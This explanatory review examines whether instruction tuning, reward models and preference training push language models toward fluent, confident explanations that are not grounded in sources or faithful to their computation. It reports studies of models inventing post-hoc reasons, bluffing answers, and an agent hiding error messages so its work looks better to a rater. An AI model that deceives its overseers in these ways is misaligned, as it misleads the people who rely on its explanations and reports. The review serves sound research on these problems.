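# Do Instruction Tuning and Reward Models Favour Fluent Explanations over Grounded Ones?

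## How models are trained to explain, and what makes an explanation grounded

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When asked a question, they often give reasons as well as an answer. The reasons can come before the answer, as a chain of thought, or after it, as a justification. Both count as explanations, and people use them to decide how much to trust what they have read.

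A model learns to write explanations, like any other text, from examples and from scores that people or other programs give to its outputs. An explanation can score well because it rests on evidence, or because it reads well and looks like a typical good explanation. How much style and form affect the score depends on what the training measures.

### The training pipeline

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across a vast collection of text, much of it from the web. The pretrained model can continue a document but does not reliably do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that turned OpenAI's pretrained GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Later methods are mostly variations on it.

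Their first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual form of instruction tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. For a request $q$ and an example answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the training minimises the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to each token of the example, given the request and the tokens before it. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The sum runs over the answer only, as *Back to Basics* (2024) specifies, so the model learns to produce answers and not requests.

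That sum does not depend on how the model itself would have reached the answer. The model learns to write reasons like those of whoever wrote the example. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) raised this point in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* about an older design, in which a separate component was trained on human-written explanations to explain a model's decisions. They argued that such training makes explanations convincing but does not guarantee that they reflect the decision.

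Recent recipes rely less on handwritten answers. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes an SFT stage that selects successful reasoning traces, including some from trial runs of reinforcement learning, and also teaches response formatting. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which follows a public recipe called Tülu 3, lists the two aims of SFT as following instructions and producing well-formatted responses. So developers deliberately teach the expected form of an answer before reward-based training begins.

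Reward models are trained on comparisons because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and any two contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. During this phase the team put helpfulness first when it conflicted with other aims. It asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. The training data for the reward model therefore favoured helpfulness, which the team described as a design choice.

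A reward model turns these comparisons into a number for any new answer. The standard way to fit one assumes the Bradley-Terry formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. An answer has a 50% chance of being preferred if the two rewards are equal, 73% if its reward is one point higher, and 95% if it is three points higher. Fitting adjusts $r$ to give the preferred answers high probabilities, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$.

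The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding five points to the reward for every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. A high reward therefore means that raters would probably prefer the answer to the alternatives they tend to see. If every answer in a comparison is poorly grounded, raters still choose one, and the reward model still learns to score answers like it more highly.

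Developers then use the reward to change what the model produces. Best-of-N is the simplest method and involves no training: the model writes N answers, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning goes further and alters the model itself. It looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

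The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model after SFT. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the probabilities of answers have moved, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the text loses coherence, according to *Back to Basics*. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the model near text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

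This objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the SFT model is equally likely to write two explanations and one scores one point higher, then with $\beta = 0.5$ the ideal trained model writes the higher-scoring one $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as often. Small, steady preferences in the reward can thus become large differences in behaviour. The penalty only limits how far the trained model moves from the SFT model, so if the SFT model already writes polished explanations that ignore the sources, the penalty helps to keep them.

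Two algorithms appear often in this literature. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how well an unfinished answer will score. *WildTrace* (2026) explains that group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) saves computation by comparing several answers to the same prompt with one another instead of using a critic. For explanations, the choice of reward matters more than the choice of algorithm.

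Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. They rearranged the exact solution above so that it expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. That leaves a loss that a developer can compute directly from pairs of answers:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

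$s(y)$ replaces the reward, and it rises as the model becomes more likely than the reference model to write $y$. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. In practice, a reward model often still chooses the pairs. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, sampled ten responses to each prompt and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, so the DPO data reflected whatever the reward model scored highly.

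The newest stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), does not use learned preferences. A rule-based checker replaces the reward model, for instance by comparing the result of a sum with the known result. The common version rewards only the final answer, so a sound argument and a muddled one earn the same reward if they reach the same correct answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) contrasts this with SFT in a formal model, where the SFT data specify an intermediate text and an answer for each question, while the RLVR data specify only the answer. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, class the answer-only reward as an outcome-level reward, a single number given once the response is complete, whereas step-level rewards score each step of the reasoning.

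### What a reward model cannot read off the text

The reward model in InstructGPT takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, and most later reward models take the same inputs. Ferreira and colleagues point out that neither such a reward model nor a human judge has access to the process that produced the answer, so neither can tell whether an explanation describes that process. More careful raters would not help. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge this at all, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

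*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) argues that training on human feedback rewards responses that seem coherent to a rater, which is "effectively equivalent to optimizing for plausibility". The paper doesn't test this with a training experiment. The argument is stronger when "grounded" means faithful to the model's computation than when it means supported by a source passage. A rater who has the passage can check a claim against it, and so can a reward model if the passage is in the prompt, but neither can inspect the computation. Any account of how rewards affect "grounded" explanations therefore has to distinguish these two meanings.

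### Four properties of an explanation

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems, which depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms that persuades a layperson, while a doctor spots the faulty reasoning. Faithfulness is how well the explanation reports what actually influenced the model's answer. Source support is whether the cited or supplied text backs the claim. For systems that retrieve documents before they answer, citation faithfulness is whether the model used the passage it cites.

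An invented example shows how these can differ. A user asks which planet has the hottest surface and supplies two documents. One is an astronomy text containing the sentence "Venus is the hottest planet, because its thick carbon dioxide atmosphere traps heat." The other is a page of quiz answers with Venus on the list. The model answers "Venus". Suppose deleting the quiz page changes the answer to Mercury, while deleting the astronomy text changes nothing. Then the quiz page determined the answer. Here are three explanations the model might give.

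| Explanation | Plausible | Faithful | Cited text supports it | Citation faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Its thick carbon dioxide atmosphere traps heat", citing the astronomy text | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "The quiz page lists Venus", citing the quiz page | Weakly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Venus is the planet nearest the Sun", citing the astronomy text | To some readers | No | No | No |

Most raters would choose the explanation about the atmosphere, with good reason, since it is true and teaches the user something. Its weakness shows only when the quiz page is wrong. The model would then repeat the page's error, and the explanation about atmospheres and heat would not have warned the user that the answer came from a quiz page. Another model might write the same sentence after really relying on the astronomy text. The two identical responses would receive the same reward, although only the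 second is faithful.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Agarwal and colleagues grant that a student who asks for the value of 5! wants to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, whatever the model did internally. They contrast this student with a doctor who reads that a model based its estimate of epilepsy risk on blood counts, when it had used the number of days since the patient's last appointment.

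Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the strictest definition of a faithful citation. The cited document must have been retrieved by the system, support the statement, and have had a causal effect on it. Most earlier evaluations tested only for support. Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalisation when a model already has its answer and then looks for a passage to match.

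Khan and Bhuyan (2026) give an example of this in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and ran the prompt again. The model gave the same answer, but its citation followed the matching words to the cartoon summary, even though the article on Ledger was still among the documents.

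### Describing a decision and driving it

Researchers test the faithfulness of ordinary explanations in much the same way, by changing the input and checking whether the answer and the stated reasons change. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model was given a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and was asked whether it followed that the man was outdoors. The model gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it gave 93.8% to "entailment", meaning that it did follow. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and it did not mention the added word "greyish".

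That explanation is plausible but, by this test, unfaithful. The case is slightly odd because "greyish" is no reason to think that anybody is outdoors, so it is hard to imagine what a faithful explanation would have looked like. Herrewijnen and colleagues list several such difficulties. The same model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and removing a comma can change an answer. A model may also keep its answer after the relevant words are removed, because it relies on what it learned in pretraining. Single cases are therefore weak evidence, and researchers need rates over many prompts with a proper comparison. Jacovi and Goldberg had already urged researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since no short text can capture a model's whole computation.

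Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) noted in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that if explanations are scored by how often they mention the decisive word, a model could get a perfect score by repeating its entire input as the explanation. A faithful explanation has to mention influential words more often than words that made no difference. Correlation measures such as the phi-CCT are meant to capture this.

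The 2024 paper also distinguishes two meanings of "faithful". Explanatory faithfulness means that the explanation describes the decision, and a justification written after the answer can meet this standard. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning, which is possible only if the reasoning comes first. A researcher can test for this dependence by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. If the model in the Venus example had written its argument about the atmosphere before answering, the researcher could change the argument to say that the heat escapes. If the model still answered "Venus", its answer did not depend on the argument.

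*RFEval* (2026) bases its benchmark on a test of this kind, and also requires the reasoning and the answer to take the same side, both before and after the change. A model can still pass when its reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer. For example, the quiz page might have led the model to write the argument about the atmosphere, and that argument might then have led to the answer. The answer would depend on the reasoning, but the reasoning would not mention the quiz page.

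### Fluency, convention and the claims to test

An explanation can also sound right because it is fluent or because it is conventional. Fluency is how easily a text reads, and researchers often measure it by how predictable the text is to a language model. A conventional explanation is complete, stepwise, confident and neatly formatted, which is the form that test sets and preference data tend to reward. "The quiz page lists Venus" is fluent but unconventional. Some writers would call the conventional form "benchmark-style", but that is a descriptive label, not an established measure. Experiments measure individual features of this form, such as length, formatting or expressed certainty, and results for one feature may not apply to another.

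Explanations that follow a conventional form are often well grounded too. Working through a problem in steps can expose a mistake, and a complete answer has more room for evidence. A reward model that gives high scores to long, orderly explanations may therefore be responding to their content. Whether training favours fluent explanations over grounded ones depends on three claims, each of which could be true without the next.

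1. Rewards favour style when content is held fixed. The cleanest test uses matched pairs, two answers that differ mainly in one feature, such as the presence of bullet points. If people or reward models prefer one version consistently, they are rewarding the feature itself. One possible cause is typicality bias, a preference for text that feels familiar.

2. Optimising such rewards loosens explanations from evidence. This does not follow from a bias in the scores, because a model might learn better formatting and keep its grounding intact. It takes a comparison of models before and after training, with separate measures for source support and faithfulness. InstructGPT is an early warning against assuming the worst. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, it made things up in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. That is a gain in source support across the pipeline as a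 whole, and it leaves faithfulness unmeasured.

3. Rewards for grounding can prevent the loosening. For source support the route is fairly plain, since a checker can compare a claim with a passage. Faithfulness is harder, because the reward needs information that the text does not contain, such as whether the answer changes when the quiz page is gone. A reward that checks only whether citations fit would give full marks to the model that answered from the quiz page and cited the astronomy text.

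## Theoretical reasons a text-based reward may favour conventional explanations

A reward model scores only the text, so an invented explanation gets the same score as a faithful one with the same wording. Several theoretical papers analyse how training for high scores of this kind affects a model, and what else must be true for conventional explanations to gain an advantage.

### What a text-only scorer can reward

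Suppose a developer wants faithful explanations and would add a bonus $b$ to the reward for each one. The scorer cannot observe faithfulness. At best it can learn how often explanations that read like $y$ turn out to be faithful, and award

$$b \cdot P(\text{faithful} \mid x, y).$$

If 60 out of 100 explanations with the same wording are faithful, the scorer gives all 100 a reward of $0.6b$, including the 40 invented ones, so training does nothing to make invented explanations faithful. Training may also lead the model to use that wording regardless of what produced its answer. If only 20 in 100 are then faithful, the scorer will still give each one $0.6b$ until the developer refits it. Even this scorer must be fitted to explanations labelled as faithful or unfaithful, and ordinary preference data do not include those labels.

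*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires that any check on an explanation be able to refute it and rest on something the explanation cannot influence. A score computed from the explanation's text fails this requirement. In the Venus example, deleting the quiz page and asking again would meet it. Such tests are still proxies, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, and they may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

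Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a more general result about feedback from people who see only part of what an AI system did. In their main example, an agent installs software while a person reads the log, and the agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. When the log says nothing about a package, the person has to guess whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. The proof assumes that the person judges each log by the value they expect, given their beliefs about what happened. With enough comparisons, standard training then learns

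$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid o(s))}\,[\,G(s')\,],$$

where $s$ is what really happened, $o(s)$ is the part the person saw, $B$ is the person's belief about the rest, and $G$ is the true value. The trained agent maximises how good its work looks. If the person seldom suspects suppressed errors, suppressing them becomes the best policy.

The theorem applies when the policy that looks best is not actually the best. Compared with the best policy, it must then show "deceptive inflation", "overjustification" or both. Deceptive inflation means that the person overestimates the results by more. Overjustification means that the agent sacrifices real value so that the person underestimates the results by less, for instance by filling the log with unwanted detail. The result extends to DPO.

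Treating an omitted cue as a suppressed error message, or a long stepwise justification as a padded log, is an inference, because the proof assumes that what the person sees depends on the state of the environment and not directly on what the system tells them. An explanation is something the system tells them. The analogy is closer for source support. Lang and colleagues note that ChatGPT users can give a thumbs up or down without seeing the web pages that the model read. A rater who does not open the sources is judging from incomplete information, as is the person reading the log.

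Better modelling of raters would close only part of this gap. When two outcomes look identical to a rater, comparisons reveal only the average of their values, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each outcome is, and many different pairs of values give the same average. Lang and colleagues ran four small simulations, and standard training found the best action in none of them. An algorithm that knew the simulated person's beliefs found it in three, but they attributed one of those successes to luck.

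### Why an honest account can score lower

A text-based reward gives the same score to a faithful explanation and an invented one that reads the same. It favours the invented one when the truth reads worse. Ferreira and colleagues describe prompts that forbid a model to use some of the information in front of it, such as worked solutions to a maths problem. If the model uses the solutions anyway, its answer can benefit, but an explanation that admits this looks like a breach of the instruction, while one that leaves it out looks compliant.

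Chua and Evans (2025) suggest in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that explanations admitting a cue's influence may score lower even without such an instruction. They added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured answer B, and kept the cases where the cue changed the model's answer. A reward model has no record of that change, so it may score an explanation that truthfully cites the professor as if the reason were made up. Raters may also prefer a simple argument to one that expresses a lot of doubt.

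To test this, they collected pairs of responses that gave the same answer to the same question, one admitting the cue's influence and one not. They asked GPT-4o to rate each response from 0 to 10 for following instructions. Excluding ties, GPT-4o gave the response without the admission a higher score in 63% to 71% of pairs, depending on which model had written them. Some prompts had told the model not to be swayed by the cue, which would justify a lower score for admitting its influence, but the preference also appeared for cues with no such warning. The researchers used GPT-4o in place of commercial reward models they could not obtain, so the result makes the mechanism plausible but does not show that it operated in any company's training.

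Choosing the shorter response also selected the unfaithful one in 69% to 82% of decided cases. A reward model that gives long answers higher scores might therefore favour honest admissions. Some features of the conventional form can increase faithfulness while others reduce it.

### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, give a reason why familiar wording might score well whatever its content. They wanted to explain why tuned chatbots give so little variety, for example by telling the same joke about coffee again and again. Their hypothesis comes from psychology. People tend to like what they have met before, and they tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. If raters bring these habits to their comparisons, the reward learned from them has two main parts:

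$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x).$$

Here $q$ is the true quality of the answer. The second term is a bonus for typicality, which the team measures by the answer's log-probability under the starting model, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bias. The term $\epsilon(x)$ is noise that depends only on the prompt.

The consequence follows from the exact solution given earlier, in which the ideal trained model writes each answer with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Substituting the biased reward, and leaving out $(x,y)$ for brevity, gives

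$$\pi^* \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot e^{(q + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + \epsilon)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\alpha/\beta} \cdot e^{q/\beta} \cdot e^{\epsilon/\beta}.$$

The noise factor is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. What remains is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{q(x,y)/\beta}.$$

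An exponent above 1 exaggerates the starting model's differences in probability. If a conventional explanation starts out twice as likely as a grounded one of equal quality, and $\alpha/\beta = 2$, the trained model writes the conventional one $2^3 = 8$ times as often. The grounded explanation becomes equally likely only if its quality is higher by $\beta \ln 8$, or about $2.08\beta$. Without the bias, it would need to be higher by only $\beta \ln 2$, or about $0.69\beta$. The table shows how many times as often the trained model writes the conventional explanation.

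| Quality advantage of the grounded explanation | No typicality bias | $\alpha/\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| $0.69\beta$ | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| $1\beta$ | 0.74 | 2.9 |
| $2.08\beta$ | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| $3\beta$ | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In the row for $1\beta$, the bias keeps the better explanation in the minority, when it would otherwise have become the more common one.

More generally, if the conventional explanation starts out $R$ times as likely, the grounded one needs a quality advantage of $(\alpha + \beta)\ln R$ to become equally likely after training. Lowering $\beta$, which lets training move further from the starting model, reduces the required advantage. But optimising the same reward harder cannot bring it below $\alpha \ln R$, because that part comes from the raters' bias.

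The derivation uses the same model to measure typicality and as the starting point for training. The starting point has usually had supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but the team measured typicality with pretrained models. A neatly numbered explanation may be likely under the fine-tuned model but less likely under a pretrained one, since much of the web is not written that way. The argument therefore applies most directly to fluent, predictable wording, and applies to the conventional form only where that form is also familiar.

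### Measuring the bias

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates $\alpha$ from HelpSteer, a dataset in which each response has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs of responses that shared a prompt and a correctness rating. They computed how predictable each response was to two large pretrained models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and used a Bradley-Terry regression to test whether predictability helped forecast which response was rated more helpful.

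Among response pairs matched exactly on correctness, the estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When the gap in predictability grew by one standard deviation, the odds that the more typical response won rose by a factor of 1.42 to 1.47. The estimates fell slightly, to between 0.46 and 0.49, when the analysis used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted statistically for correctness instead.

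The matching controls only for correctness. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness, and a rater may have good reason to prefer the clearer one. If clear writing is also more predictable, the estimate of bias includes some preference for real quality. In a further check, five smaller pretrained models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs from four preference datasets. This result may also partly reflect quality, because the check did not control even for correctness.

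The estimates also cannot be substituted directly into the formula for the trained model, because the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, whereas the regression used the average per token. If the bonus depends on the average, the exponent for answers of $N$ tokens becomes $1 + \alpha/(\beta N)$. With $\alpha = 0.57$, $\beta = 0.5$ and 200 tokens, the exponent is 1.006, far below the 3 in the worked example.

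A small change in the exponent can matter because whole answers differ enormously in probability. If a reward model reproduces the raters' odds of 1.42, ideal training multiplies the relative frequency of the more typical answer by $1.42^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2 when $\beta = 0.5$ and about 33 when $\beta = 0.1$. The data support a moderate preference for typical answers among raters, but its effect on a trained model depends heavily on how far training can move the model from its starting point.

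### The reward for guessing

Conventional explanations also sound confident. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that common tests reward confidence even when the model has no basis for it. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability $p$ of being right, a guess has an expected score of

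$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0 = p,$$

and abstaining scores 0. Guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero, so even a random birthday, with a chance of 1 in 365, beats an honest refusal. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded in this right-or-wrong way. The other, WildBench, uses a model judge and a ten-point scale, on which "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains invented facts. Search tools do not remove the incentive, since guessing still pays whenever the search finds nothing useful.

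Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score of answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 70% likely to be right would lose 2 points on average by answering, and does better to abstain. Santosh Vempala, one of the co-authors, describes the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. It identifies the behaviour that scores best, and leaves open how strongly training on such scores changes a model.

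The calculation concerns answers, and extending it to explanations is an inference. Explanations can also include admissions of ignorance, such as "I found no source for this" or "I cannot tell what led me to this answer". If graders give these no credit, an invented reason is worth trying whenever it might convince them. Explanations are also harder to grade than most factual questions, because the grader may have nothing to compare them with, such as the correct date for a question about a birthday.

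Suppose a grader detects an invented reason with probability $d$, deducts $k$ points when it does, and otherwise gives one point. The invented reason has an expected score of $(1-d) - dk$, which is positive when $d$ is below $1/(1+k)$. With a penalty of 9 points, the grader has to catch more than one invention in ten for the expected score to be negative. That may be achievable for fabricated citations. However, a text-only grader has almost no chance of catching a true and well-supported reason that had no influence on the answer, so a larger penalty barely helps in that case.

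Graders of explanations can also choose from more than two marks. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended responses can contain several errors, and that a model can hedge or omit a doubtful detail instead of refusing to answer. A preference-based reward might score a careful hedge quite well. The incentive to bluff therefore depends on whether raters mark down expressions of uncertainty, which the calculation cannot establish.

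### Indifference to truth

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) makes a philosophical version of the case, drawing on Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*. For Frankfurt, a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter does not care what is true and aims only at an effect on the listener. DeVilling takes from earlier work the premise that raters penalise admitted uncertainty, and argues that training on human feedback builds this indifference into a model without any intention to deceive, because the reward depends on the rater's impression. One of the paper's examples is a chatbot that says a package should arrive in three to five business days, although it has no access to shipping records.

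The paper also separates calibration from humility. If a model assigns 70% confidence to each of 50 answers and gets 35 right, its internal confidence is perfectly calibrated. But if it states all 50 answers flatly, readers cannot tell which to doubt. Training a model to have accurate internal confidence therefore may not change how certain its explanations sound. DeVilling proposes comparing the confidence a text expresses with the evidence behind it, but concedes that measuring the evidence is an unsolved problem.

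The paper offers no new experiments, and its claim that "truth carries no gradient" in such training is too strong, because raters notice some falsehoods and mark them down. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on human preferences reduces certain errors, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The claim is much more accurate for faithfulness, which raters cannot check.

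### When quality outweighs style

None of these arguments predicts how large the effect will be in a real model. Pan and colleagues treat biases towards length and against faithful reasoning as signs of a single tension between the measured reward and true reasoning quality, but acknowledge that this view makes no formal predictions. The formulas above describe ideal training with unlimited comparisons, and actual training falls well short of that.

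Style can also be a useful sign of quality. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a reward model that relies on surface cues because they predict the preferred answer in its training data. Rewarding such a cue selects better answers as long as that connection holds. However, the model being trained may learn to produce the cue without the quality that used to come with it.

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, give a rule for the effect of favouring likely text. If $f$ is any measurable feature of an answer and $\gamma$ is the exponent on the model's probabilities, then

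$$\frac{d}{d\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[f] = \operatorname{Cov}(f, \log p).$$

Raising the exponent makes a feature more common if it tends to occur in likelier answers, and less common if it tends to occur in less likely ones. Typicality bias would therefore improve grounding if the more predictable explanations of a given answer were also better grounded.

Zenn and Geiping measured the relationship between an answer's likelihood and its correctness, using small open models on six benchmarks. Likelier answers were often more accurate across different questions in the same benchmark, but there was no consistent relationship among repeated answers to the same question. The second result is more relevant here because preference training compares answers to the same prompt. It suggests that a push towards predictable text has no reliable effect on correctness. The effect on grounding may differ, and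 testing it would require measuring source support or faithfulness directly.

In the typicality formula, a large enough advantage in quality always outweighs a difference in typicality. Developers can give source-supported explanations that advantage by showing raters the passage and heavily penalising unsupported claims. The same approach does not work for faithfulness. When raters have good reason to prefer an unfaithful explanation, as in the Venus example, the faithful one has lower measured quality, and giving quality more weight increases its disadvantage.

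## What people reward: rating experiments and public votes

The estimate of typicality bias came from existing ratings, so it could not fully separate the effect of familiar wording from that of clear wording. Experiments separate the two better by changing the wording and comparing the ratings. Public votes are less controlled but provide far more data, from people asking their own questions.

### Confident wording and missed errors

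In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first asked what a single quality score captures. They gave crowd workers 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by instruction-tuned models of the time. Some workers marked each text for ten kinds of error, while others gave it an overall score from 1 to 5 using whatever criteria they thought important. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresenting material from the request, which is a failure of source support, both lowered it much less.

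In the main experiment, a hidden instruction told five models to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Another pair of instructions asked for technical language or for simple words suited to a child. Crowd workers marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers checked 300 examples of each kind of error to estimate the true rates. The workers generally reported too few factual errors, and the shortfall was larger for assertive answers than for cautious ones.

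In one comparison, the workers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, because cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. Cautious answers also received the lowest overall scores. Kalai and colleagues' argument about bluffing depends on raters marking down expressions of uncertainty, as these workers did.

The comparison is imperfect because the instructions changed the content of the models' answers as well as their style. The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the researchers had to leave refusals out of the error analysis. The "true" error rates also depend on the researchers' own judgement.

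Hosking and colleagues draw on research showing that a speaker's style affects how trustworthy and intelligent listeners think the speaker is. They also suspect that raters' first impressions of an answer influence their other judgements of it. Raters marked answers as less factual when a model had written them for a different request, although a mismatch with the request does not make a statement false.

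Neither idea is the same as the preference for easy reading that may lie behind typicality bias. Workers in fact tended to give higher scores to more complex answers (a correlation of 0.53) and to more assertive ones (0.68). The preference for complexity may have been partly justified, because the researchers found fewer factual errors in the more complex answers. Correlations like these also can't show which way the influence runs between assertiveness and perceived quality.

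In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to rate deliberately flawed answers. The raters penalised answers less for factual errors than for being too short or containing bad grammar. A likely reason is that a reader notices bad grammar at once but has to look up a date to check it.

Raters may not read responses in full. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 participants compared pairs of blurred chatbot responses, moving a mouse over the words to reveal them. They disproportionately skipped the later parts of responses. They went back to the response they eventually chose in 38% of trials, and to the one they rejected in 25%. A caveat or a list of sources at the end of an answer may therefore have little influence on the choice, although the study did not test this directly.

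### Longer explanations and user confidence

A reader who cannot check an answer may judge it by the length of its explanation. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 participants. Each participant read a model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The questions were hard enough that most participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on.

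With ordinary explanations, participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that they rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one was between 0.59 and 0.60, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on this measure, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

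A second experiment kept the answer the same and varied the explanation. Some versions ran to about 100 words, some to about 30, and some gave only the answer with a statement such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure". Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements, a negligible difference. The long versions also contained more reasons, so length was not the only thing that changed.

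Expressed certainty also had a strong and useful effect. When Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed only the cases in which the stated certainty matched the model's internal probability, participants' confidence followed the model's accuracy more closely. Readers can evidently make use of an honest "I am not sure". But the same phrase lowers their confidence in the answer, which creates a difficulty for training, because a rater choosing between two answers may mark that answer down.

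### Explanations of wrong answers

A sharper test is to attach a persuasive explanation to an answer known to be wrong. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) did this in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, using 100 questions about everyday life from two common-sense test sets. They had GPT-4o write separate arguments for and against the right answer and one wrong answer to each question. One question was where somebody without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was the bedroom, and GPT-4o's argument against it was that many households share their bedrooms.

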